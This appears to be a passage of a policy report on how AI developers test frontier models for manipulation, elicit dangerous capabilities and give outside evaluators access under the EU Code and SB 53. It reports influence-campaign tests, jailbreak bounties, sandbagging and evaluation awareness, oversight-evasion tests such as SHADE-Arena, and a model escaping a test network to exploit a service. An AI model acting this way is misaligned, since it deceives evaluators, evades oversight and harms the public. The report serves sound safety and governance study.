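Manipulation is the most useful difference between the Code and SB 53 for judging which one a developer is responding to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the Code's four default risks. The Code defines it as strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk instead covers weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. A company that adds manipulation tests after July 2025 is therefore unlikely to be doing so because of SB 53.

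Google published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after Article 55 began to apply. The new version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google labels exploratory. Google tests against it in two ways:

- The *efficacy* test is a study with human participants. It measures how far conversations with the model change people's beliefs, compared with a baseline that involves no AI.
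- The *propensity* test measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics, both in simulated conversations and in the logs of the human study.

Gemini 3.1 Pro changed beliefs more than the baseline did, with a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. If 20 of every 100 people in the baseline group changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 of every 100 did so with Gemini. This is the largest ratio Google measured, not the typical effect. Google judged the result to be below its alert threshold, a warning level that comes before the main threshold. Google's framework is based on outcomes, so a model that used many manipulative tactics but changed few minds could stay below the threshold.

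Google explained the method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with Gemini 3 Pro as the case study. The paper calls standards for this kind of test "nascent" and offers Google's approach as a contribution to best practice. Because there are so few published methods to define the state of the art, other signatories of the Code may have to match Google's method or explain why they don't.

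The timing and specificity of Google's change suggest that the Code influenced it. But Google's researchers had already tested the first Gemini models for persuasion and deception in 2024, and Google's list of manipulative tactics comes from a paper published that year. The Code probably didn't start this research, but it may well have helped turn the topic into a threshold that Google checks before release.

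The change at Anthropic is better documented. In July 2025 its framework, the RSP, did not address manipulation. In December Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and explained that SB 53 requires developers to publish such a framework. It covers the Code's four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic describes it as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and the RSP as its voluntary policy. The Index lists no RSP decision on manipulation for Opus 4.7 because the RSP has no threshold for it.

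Anthropic covers manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators but sets no threshold for it in its own framework. California doesn't require it, so the Code is the most likely source. The system cards changed in the same direction. In February, Anthropic (2026) described the dangerous-capability tests for Claude Opus 4.6 as mandated by the RSP. The Mythos Preview card in April refers to tests under both frameworks and reports that outside groups evaluated the model for harmful manipulation as well as the other three risks.

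The Mythos Preview card also introduced a test of whether a model can run an influence campaign largely by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the test, describes a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents who push back. Anthropic asked a helpful-only model to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate with fake grassroots accounts and, in a second task, to inflame divisions between groups in one country. On the first task, Mythos Preview scored 59.5 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 54.4 percent. On the second, they scored 42.1 and 33.7 percent.

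Anthropic ran the same two scenarios on Opus 4.7 at three levels of simulated platform resistance. The model outperformed Opus 4.6 in both scenarios and Mythos Preview in one. Anthropic still concluded that a person would have to direct most of the steps, because the model could not manage a full network of false personas by itself.

In a separate test, Anthropic checks whether the released model, with its safeguards, goes along with an influence campaign. In an update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 percent of simulated influence operations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90 percent. These figures measure the safeguards more than the models' ability to run a campaign.

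Anthropic may instead have designed its tests with the US midterm elections of November 2026 in mind, since a model that helped suppress votes would embarrass an AI company in an election year. In July, Anthropic added a longer election-integrity test to its card for Claude Opus 5, alongside the influence-operation tests. The Code better explains why manipulation entered the compliance framework, but the election may explain which scenarios Anthropic built. If Anthropic keeps the influence-campaign test in its 2027 cards, the election will be a weaker explanation.

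OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from the law on persuasion. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, and the company's 2024 card for GPT-4o rated the model "medium" for it. Version 2 dropped the category in April 2025, and OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and monitoring instead. The third draft of the Code, published about a month earlier, already named harmful manipulation.

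OpenAI then signed the Code, but the Future of Life Institute found no manipulation test in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card. The outside testers OpenAI named worked on biology, cyberattack, AI research and scheming. OpenAI may have assessed manipulation in its Model Report, or in some way it did not publish. The public can still see less than it could in 2024, even after a year of the Code.

Muse Spark's safety report has no section on manipulation, but Meta tested the model's social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) as a cyber capability, using a helpful-only version. Meta concluded that the model would not materially change the threat from large-scale fraud. These tests cover only part of what the Code means by manipulation, because scamming one person differs from running a campaign to shift public opinion. Meta has not signed the Code.

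xAI did sign, and its card for Grok 4.1 treats manipulation as a tendency of the model. It uses a benchmark for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor on both manipulation and deception, and xAI attached no threshold to either. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model can change anyone's beliefs.

Signing the Code therefore doesn't predict manipulation testing very well. Of four developers that signed, Google and Anthropic built substantial tests, xAI used a benchmark that misses most of the problem, and OpenAI published no manipulation tests. If the Code had worked as a uniform requirement, their testing would be more alike.

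### Human uplift trials

The Code's example methods include human uplift studies. In a typical laboratory trial, novices all attempt the same task with internet access, and a randomly chosen half can also use the model. This comes closer than a quiz to measuring the risk in practice, because answering a question about a virus doesn't require being able to grow one.

None of the nine cards reports a controlled trial of the flagship model itself, according to the Future of Life Institute. The companies had run such trials on earlier models:

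- Google cited a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that measured how much several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices in a physical laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund it and coordinated it.
- Anthropic ran two trials for Opus 4.6. One examined whether the model could stand in for a creative expert biologist, and the other asked PhD-level scientists to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus.
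- OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since the card for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025.

Anthropic still ran uplift trials in 2026, but not for every major release, so the finding depends on which model counts as the flagship. The Mythos Preview card lists two trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. The Index assessed Opus 4.7, the model Anthropic sold to the public, for which the company relied on expert red-teaming and automated tests instead. Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 less capable than Mythos Preview. Testing the strongest model and inferring that a weaker one poses no greater risk is defensible, provided that the weaker model has no particular strength that its own trial would have revealed.

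Time and cost are probably part of the reason for the gap. A laboratory trial takes months and needs participants, supervisors and safe materials, while developers now release models every few months. The results are also less useful to the companies than they used to be. Once OpenAI treats a model as "High" on biology and adds the matching safeguards, a trial that confirmed the danger would not change what it does. A trial that found little uplift might let it remove some safeguards, but few companies would want to do that because of one study. Outsiders lose more when trials aren't run, because a trial is one of the few ways to check whether the cheaper tests reflect real risk.

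The Code has had no visible effect on developers' use of uplift studies. It lists them as one option among several, so a developer that chose question sets and red-teaming instead has not broken it. Even the Panoplia trial came about more because of a voluntary industry body than because of a regulator.

### The shortage of public tests

Developers have standard tests for mathematics and coding, but not for manipulation or loss of control. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap in *Bench-2-CoP*. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, and chose five that might bear on the Code's concerns, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

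The researchers then sorted every question by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. Human experts and three language models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels best matched the experts', labelled the remaining questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

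On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent tested reliability. One question can count towards both. Only 31 questions in the whole set concerned cyberattack, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 concerned autonomy. Three capabilities central to loss of control had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research.

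The zeros are less alarming than they look because the six benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, and were not designed to detect an AI that escapes its operators. Prandi and colleagues also left out the biosecurity questions of SecureBio, a research organisation, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use them. They acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by models. Anthropic's 2026 cards include SHADE-Arena, which directly tests evasion of oversight by having a model try to do something harmful without a monitor noticing. Most of these specialised tests are specific to one company or its contractors, so a regulator cannot easily compare their results.

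Only 642 of the questions in the study, about a third of one percent, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The study puts coverage of manipulation risk at 88.2 percent, but that figure doesn't show that the risk is well covered, because it adds up the questions on hallucination, social bias and three other categories and counts a question twice if it falls into two categories.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated work situation, to see whether models that behave well on the published questions also do so when the questions are disguised. When they counted only the worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

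The dashboard lets a user decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight on capability, the result is:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

For example, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets an adjusted score of 80 when *w* is 0 and about 63 when *w* is 0.5. The adjustment makes sense if a badly behaved weak model is less dangerous than a badly behaved strong one. But it is a crude substitute for measuring dangerous capabilities directly, because general ability is a poor predictor of skill in a specific field such as virology.

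Seven of the nine companies, including Anthropic, which scored best overall, got their lowest scores on manipulation. The tests may partly explain this. Emmerson and colleagues had a person check whether the reworded items still tested the same harm, and 83 percent did, but the manipulation items were the least likely to. The researchers also caution that the scores do not measure legal compliance.

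*CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation in longer conversations, comparing 13 models on 1,000 samples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average manipulation scores above 30, significantly different from those of the other nine models. More capable models tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception.

On this benchmark, a model from the company that does the most published manipulation testing was among the most manipulative, while one from the company that publishes none did comparatively well. The two results are compatible because *CogManip* measures how manipulatively a model behaves, while Google's threshold depends on whether the model changes people's minds. Public benchmarks can easily cover the behaviour, but measuring the effect takes a study with human participants, and Google was the only company in the Index to report one.

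## How developers draw out a model's capabilities

A score on a dangerous-capability test depends on both the model and how hard the testers tried to draw out its capabilities. The leading developers already used most of the standard elicitation techniques in 2025. The biggest visible change since then came from Meta, which has not signed the Code. The Code is the only legal instrument with a rule on elicitation, so Meta's change is hard to attribute to the law.

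Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A model that fails to break into a test server might succeed with a better prompt or more time, whereas a success shows that it has the ability, unless it saw the solution in training. A low score therefore supports releasing the model only if the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would. The developer, which usually wants to release the model, decides how hard to try.

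The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. For comparison, the policy Anthropic described in its August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 called for new tests once a model had gained the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods. The policy also called for new tests after six months' worth of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

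### Repeated attempts

The simplest technique is to let the model try again. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is:

P(success within *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance of failing once, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance of failing every time. With *p* = 0.10 and *k* = 12, the chance of twelve failures in a row is 0.9^12, or about 0.28, so the model has about a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators call this figure pass@12, and the single-attempt figure pass@1.

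| Attempts allowed (*k*) | Chance of at least one success when *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 30 | 96% |

Suppose a developer's framework treats a score of 50 percent as dangerous. The same model could count as safe if testers allow six attempts and dangerous if they allow seven, so the threshold must specify the number of attempts. Developers choose different numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI ran each of its hacking challenges 16 times for GPT-5.5 and reported the chance of success within 12 attempts. Meta reported results for every number of attempts from 1 to 30 on Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking challenges. Meta's approach is more useful to outsiders because they can compare its results with any other developer's.

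The formula fails when attempts are not independent. It also overstates the benefit of retries when applied to an average success rate across tasks that differ in difficulty. If a model always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the other nine, its average success rate is 10 percent, and it is still 10 percent after twelve attempts at each task.

According to a footnote in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an average success rate of 11 percent on CyScenarioBench, a set of cyberattack scenarios, and solved 5 of the 11 scenarios at least once. OpenAI did not disclose the number of attempts. If the scenarios were equally hard, about five attempts at each would produce that result, and with enough further attempts the model would probably solve all eleven. But the figures also fit a model that solves five scenarios about a quarter of the time and can't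 solve the other six at all, in which case more attempts would add nothing. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures how much a patient attacker would gain by making more attempts.

Attempts can also depend on one another. A model may make the same mistake every time, so that twelve attempts are little more useful than one, or it may learn from notes on its earlier failures, so that later attempts are more likely to succeed.

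The right value of *k* also depends on the type of misuse. A hacker learns immediately whether a break-in worked, though each failure may alert the defenders. Someone with twelve protocols for growing a virus might need weeks in a laboratory to find out which, if any, works.

### Computing time, tools and other techniques

Many current models can spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests for harmful content at the lowest reasoning settings, which most users get, and tests capabilities at the maximum setting to get an upper bound. That is sensible, but the maximum setting is not always the strongest. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without its extended-reasoning mode, Deep Think, and found that the model did significantly worse on cyber tests with it.

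Other developers have taken shortcuts here. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic used extended thinking in most of its biological and chemical tests of Claude Opus 4.7 but ran the cyber tests without it and at default effort, with a separate tool that let the model reason between steps. This may not have mattered much, because Opus 4.7 scored 96 percent on Cybench in single attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro runs the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel computation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats results for the ordinary version as strong proxies for Pro, which OpenAI tested separately only where it thought the setting could materially change the risk. This inference from a weaker setting to a stronger one is less secure than inferring that a weaker model is safe because a stronger one was. Meta wrote a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety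 & Preparedness Report*, for its mode with extended reasoning and several cooperating agents, but repeated only a selection of the tests.

Tools and scaffolds matter most for tasks with many steps. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it act, shows it the results and prompts it to continue. For Muse Spark's hacking tests, Meta used a simple loop of reasoning and action, with a command line, Python and a version of Linux that comes with hacking software. The model could install more programs, and on long tasks the scaffold condensed the working history to fit within the model's memory limit. Google's scaffold for cyber tests made the model think in several stages. Meta ran some sensitive chemical and biological tests on isolated machines with no external tools, and it acknowledged that the results were a lower bound on the model's abilities.

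Meta's comparison of Muse Spark with its rivals shows why testers need helpful-only versions of models, which don't refuse requests. Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its chemical and biological capability comparisons because the model refused so often. It compared Muse Spark's social engineering only with open models, which anyone can download, because the closed ones refused. Anthropic has helpful-only versions of its own models, so in July 2026 it could report both what Claude Opus 5 was able to do and whether it refused. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. Outside testers depend on the developer for a helpful-only version.

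Fine-tuning, which means further training on a particular kind of task, can do more than remove refusals. A tester could train a model on solved hacking challenges and then measure how well it does on new ones. Developers report least about this technique. The Future of Life Institute's tables of reported methods for 2025 and 2026 show no developer that fine-tuned a model to raise its dangerous capabilities. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights or downloaded an open model could fine-tune it, though one defence of leaving out this test is that ordinary customers cannot retrain a closed model at will.

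Developers also use expert prompting. Before testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic studied the model's failures on biological and chemical tasks and rewrote the prompts accordingly. The AI Security Institute gives its testers similar advice, and also suggests prompts that make a model break a problem into parts. It calls elicitation part science and part craft, and warns that methods often transfer poorly from one model to the next. Testers who reuse prompts refined on an older model may therefore underestimate a newer one's capabilities.

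### What the Code requires

Appendix 3.2 of the Code's European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers nearly all of these techniques. Its examples are adapting computing time, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Beyond the general duty to use at least state-of-the-art methods, signatories must meet two minimum standards:

- They must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the relevant risk scenario.
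- They must match the way people will use the model, including the scaffolds and tools that developers already attach to similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own.

The second standard rises automatically as products improve. If rival models become popular inside coding agents, a developer has to test its own model inside an equivalent agent.

The first is harder to pin down, because the Code does not specify what a misuser can afford. Its separate rules on protecting models from theft describe one kind of adversary, a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found flaws and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. At that price, a group like this could spend a tenth of its budget on hacking and get about 2,000 runs.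 A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has about a 1 percent chance of success in 12 attempts and an 86 percent chance in 2,000. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success, which will often be false. Still, a well-funded group would clearly not stop at a dozen attempts.

Signatories do not always have to meet the full standard. They may run lighter tests during development that need not meet Appendix 3, and they may use less advanced methods where these conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

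"State of the art" is also hard to check from outside. The Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but names no body to decide where that forefront lies. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the policy think tank The Future Society with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that acceptance by developers should not settle the question, and that any researcher could advance the state of the art with evidence that survives peer review or independent reproduction. The memo proposes that a method should count if it is feasible for developers, proportionate to the risk and open to independent checking, and recommends that the AI Office keep a register of such methods.

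A register would help with the circularity of judging companies by a standard they largely define through their own practice, but it can't show whether a developer used a method well. To know that a test drew out too little, somebody has to draw out more, which often takes a helpful-only version of the model and a lot of computing time. Signatories describe their elicitation in the confidential Model Report and include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can therefore look for obvious failures, such as a model that gave up because a tool was broken, but the public usually can't.

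Even careful readers of the public documents can misreport how a result was scored. In its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Cybench result for Opus 4.7 in two different ways. One table calls it success within ten attempts, and another calls it single-attempt success averaged over ten trials. The difference is trivial at 96 percent, but for a model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts, the first method would give about 65 percent and the second 10 percent.

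### Reported elicitation in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute applied the same elicitation indicator to developers' flagship models in the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of its Index, so the results are roughly comparable. Between editions, the flagship model changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 at Anthropic, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 at OpenAI, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro at Google, from Llama 4 to Muse Spark at Meta, and from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 at xAI.

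| Technique reported | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts or more computing time | Both years | Both years | Both years | 2026 only | Neither |
| Tools or scaffolds | Both years | Both years | Both years | 2026 only | Neither |
| Helpful-only or reduced-refusal version | Both years | Both years | Neither | 2026 only | 2026 only |
| Expert or multi-turn prompting | 2025 only | Both years | Both years | Neither | Neither |
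| Fine-tuning to raise dangerous capability | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported nothing in either year, and Mistral, which only the later Index covers, reported nothing in 2026.

The indicator measures how clearly a company explains its elicitation, so a change in the table shows a change in disclosure, and any change in practice has to be inferred. The institute also gives examples instead of full lists, so Anthropic may well have kept improving its prompts in 2026 without the institute mentioning it.

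The earlier column isn't a clean pre-Act baseline either, because GPT-5 came out a few days after the Act's duties began in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4 came out before the duties began.

Google's record is the most useful for that reason, and it shows that Google was already trying hard to draw out its models' capabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported 10 to 50 attempts on cyber tests and 50 on tests of deceptive behaviour. In its AI-research tests, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, so Google was checking whether many short attempts or fewer long ones draw out more in the same time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it added Deep Think across all risk areas. This practice was new, but Google probably adopted it because it had a new reasoning mode to sell. Neither year's table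 lists a helpful-only version, though the Code calls for testers to have one if it exists.

OpenAI changed its disclosure more than its methods. In both years, it reported success within 12 attempts on hacking challenges. The GPT-5 card said that OpenAI had used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and special prompts where relevant, but didn't specify in which tests. The GPT-5.5 card gives details for each risk area, such as the model's access to a computer and a browser in protein-design tests. Anthropic's list of methods is nearly the same in both years, but the 2026 list adds helpful-only versions in tests of AI research ability.

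The institute found nothing about elicitation for Llama 4, but Meta has since published one of the most detailed accounts of any developer. Some of this change must be new disclosure, since Meta may have elicited Llama 4's capabilities without reporting it. Meta presents its new safety reports as a way to show that it meets its own updated framework. California's SB 53 may be one reason Meta published its report, which runs to more than 150 pages, but the law does not require developers to explain how they elicited capabilities.

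xAI, which did sign the Code, added only one technique to its reports, a version of Grok 4.1 without safeguards.

### Technical reasons for stronger elicitation

Developers had reasons unrelated to regulation to draw out more of their models' capabilities. Their models now work as agents that carry out long tasks with tools, and a test that allows only one written answer would miss most of what customers buy. Companies build good scaffolds anyway, because scaffolds improve their products and raise the scores they advertise. Using the same software in tests for dangerous capabilities costs little extra.

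Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that does could deliberately underperform (sandbag), and repeated attempts don't help against that because it would probably do so every time.

Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark for Meta, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Meta then found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. On Meta's internal dangerous-capability tests, the model almost never mentioned that it might be in a test, and Meta did not find sufficient evidence of sandbagging. Meta added that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. Meta's evidence rests largely on what the model wrote, so it is weaker for a model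 that recognises a test without mentioning it.

Other developers have seen milder signs. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, with only modest effects on behaviour. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk area and had people read transcripts from the AI-research and misalignment tests for signs that the model knew it was being tested. These checks fit the Code's requirement to minimise deception during tests, but a developer worried about its own results would run them too. OpenAI listed sandbagging as a research topic in April 2025, before the Code was finalised.

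The largest change came from a company that refused to sign the Code, xAI signed and added little, and no signatory publicly reports the fine-tuning that the Code lists by name. If the Code were the main driver, the signatories should have changed most, and in the ways that Appendix 3.2 describes. Signatories may have done more and described it only to the AI Office. The Code could also be keeping developers from doing less, since proper elicitation takes time and money and a rushed developer could allow fewer attempts. Neither effect would show up in system cards, so although the public evidence favours the technical and commercial explanations, it doesn't exclude a legal one.

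## Who gets to test models before release

A developer whose tests miss some of its model's abilities may never notice, and outside testers are the main check on that mistake. How much they catch depends on what the developer gives them. Among the laws in force, only the EU's pushes developers to bring in outside testers before release, through the Code of Practice. Yet the UK AI Security Institute, which has no legal power to demand access to models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 while the European Commission was still holding meetings about the model.

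### The terms of access

"Access" can mean three days with a chat window or a month with the model's internals. To judge an outside test, a reader would want to know which version of the model the testers had, for how many days, with what limit on queries, and whether they could read the model's reasoning. It also matters who the testers were, who paid them and who decided what they could publish.

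Time and query limits matter more as tests get longer. In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. At that rate, twelve attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra would use nearly 900 million tokens. A tester who had GPT-6 Astra for five days could finish only two runs of that length one after another. Running them in parallel would help, but only if the developer's query limit allowed it.

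The Future of Life Institute collected the terms for four 2026 models from system cards and from a survey of the companies, some of which left questions blank.

| Term | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | UK AISI | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
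| Model version | Pre-release checkpoints (saved versions from training) | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; at most, helpful-only | At most, safety filters off, but not helpful-only | At most, helpful-only |
| Longest access | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Query limit | Not stated | Above the public limit, but capped | Above the public limit, but capped | Above the public limit, but capped |
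| Visible reasoning | Yes, in the alignment tests | Yes, for testers who need it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Payment | Not stated | Free model use and an offer of pay, which some testers decline | Google pays | Not stated |
| Publication | Testers may publish after company review | Pre-release findings need OpenAI's approval | Google publishes its own summary | Not stated; Meta summarises Apollo's findings |
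| Outside tests finished | Not stated | After wide internal use began | Not stated | Before wide internal use |

xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did not specify any outside testing. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none, and the institute found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

The pool of testers is small. Apollo Research tested three of the four models, and Irregular (a security firm) and SecureBio tested two each. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, because it lacked the capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. This shortage makes it easier for a developer to claim the Code's exception for companies that searched and found nobody qualified, and it leaves the private testers dependent on a few customers. OpenAI reported that CAISI, UK AISI and METR had no financial ties to it, but did not say the same of Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular.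 OpenAI and Google both say that payment never depends on the findings, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to embarrass the client.

No developer let its testers freely publish their pre-release findings. The survey let companies say that they had promised to reproduce an independent report unredacted in the system card, and none chose that option. The restrictions need not distort the findings. When METR published a report on an OpenAI model after the company had reviewed the report, METR said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. OpenAI also says that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private.

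Google's list of evaluators for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes no government body, although UK AISI had early access to Gemini 3, according to a question quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests. Governments can therefore test models without the public knowing, so system cards may not list every evaluator.

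Earlier models offer only a rough comparison. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model came out after the European duty in Article 55 had begun to apply, so the duty did not by itself produce long tests. The two to three weeks at OpenAI and Google are longer, but they come from other companies and describe only the tester who had the most time. Anthropic gave no figure for Opus 4.7, so outsiders cannot tell whether its terms for testers improved.

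### What the Code asks for

The Code asks for more than any of the four developers reported giving. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, outside evaluators should have adequate access to the model, information about it, time, and resources such as computing budgets and engineering support. The examples of access include the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also include three kinds of internal data:

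- *activations*, the numbers that pass through the network as it works
- *gradients*, which show how small changes to the model would alter its output
- *logits*, the raw scores from which the model picks its next word

The Code doesn't say when a developer owes a tester which of these. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill the gap by defining three levels of access:

- **AL1** gives the tester black-box access, meaning questions in and answers out, with minimal information about the model. They think it might suit a minor update.
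- **AL2** adds grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the internals, and substantial information. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** gives white-box access, including activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model, along with comprehensive information. They would consider it where the results will decide whether a company releases the model.

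They match the levels to three standards they find in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The match is their own proposal, and they expect it to change.

Grey-box access helps most with rare successes. If a model has a 2 percent chance of giving the correct next step in a laboratory protocol, a tester who samples ten answers will miss it about 82 percent of the time (0.98^10). A tester with grey-box access can read the 2 percent directly from the model's probabilities.

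All four developers in the table gave testers black-box access to their models, since even with a helpful-only model and visible reasoning, a tester sees only the text the model produces. Google's testers had the least revealing of the three versions the survey describes, a model without filters that could still refuse requests. OpenAI shared well more than minimal information with UK AISI, including unreleased versions of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the monitor's own reasoning. If Charnock and colleagues are right that grey-box access is the state of the art, GPT-5.5's testers had less than that in model access and roughly enough in information. Charnock and colleagues would probably not call this a breach, because they offer the levels as descriptions and the Code lists access types as examples.

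Signatories to the Code may not undermine an outside test by storing or analysing the testers' inputs and outputs without express permission. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them. Google says it does not log testers' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers to retain nothing "upon request", if technically feasible, which seems to reverse the Code's default of not storing the data unless testers agree. However, OpenAI's contracts may already obtain that agreement.

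### The case against open doors

Companies had objected to this part of the Code while it was in draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that the second draft went "far beyond" the evolving norm of giving selected assessors access under strict conditions. The paper objects in particular to "non-restrictive" access on request, with sufficient time, engineering support and computing budgets. It proposes that the Code allow alternatives that take place after release, such as outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws).

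Bug bounties are a poor substitute for independent evaluation. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the model's safeguards on all five of the bounty's biology questions. This measures how well the safeguards hold, but not what the model could do without them. The bounty also put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. The final Code still requires independent evaluators, and mentions bug bounties as an example of monitoring after release.

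The security concerns raised by Charnock and colleagues have become stronger since their draft came out. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular had let one of its models reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, and that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. They propose safeguards from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened what, on-site reading rooms and a named liaison. These would protect secrets fairly well but would do less to stop an agent from escaping a badly built test network, which depends on the tester's competence. The developers' own tests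 had the same problem that summer, so the incident is a better argument for secure test environments than for keeping outsiders away.

### Institute agreements, 2024 to 2026

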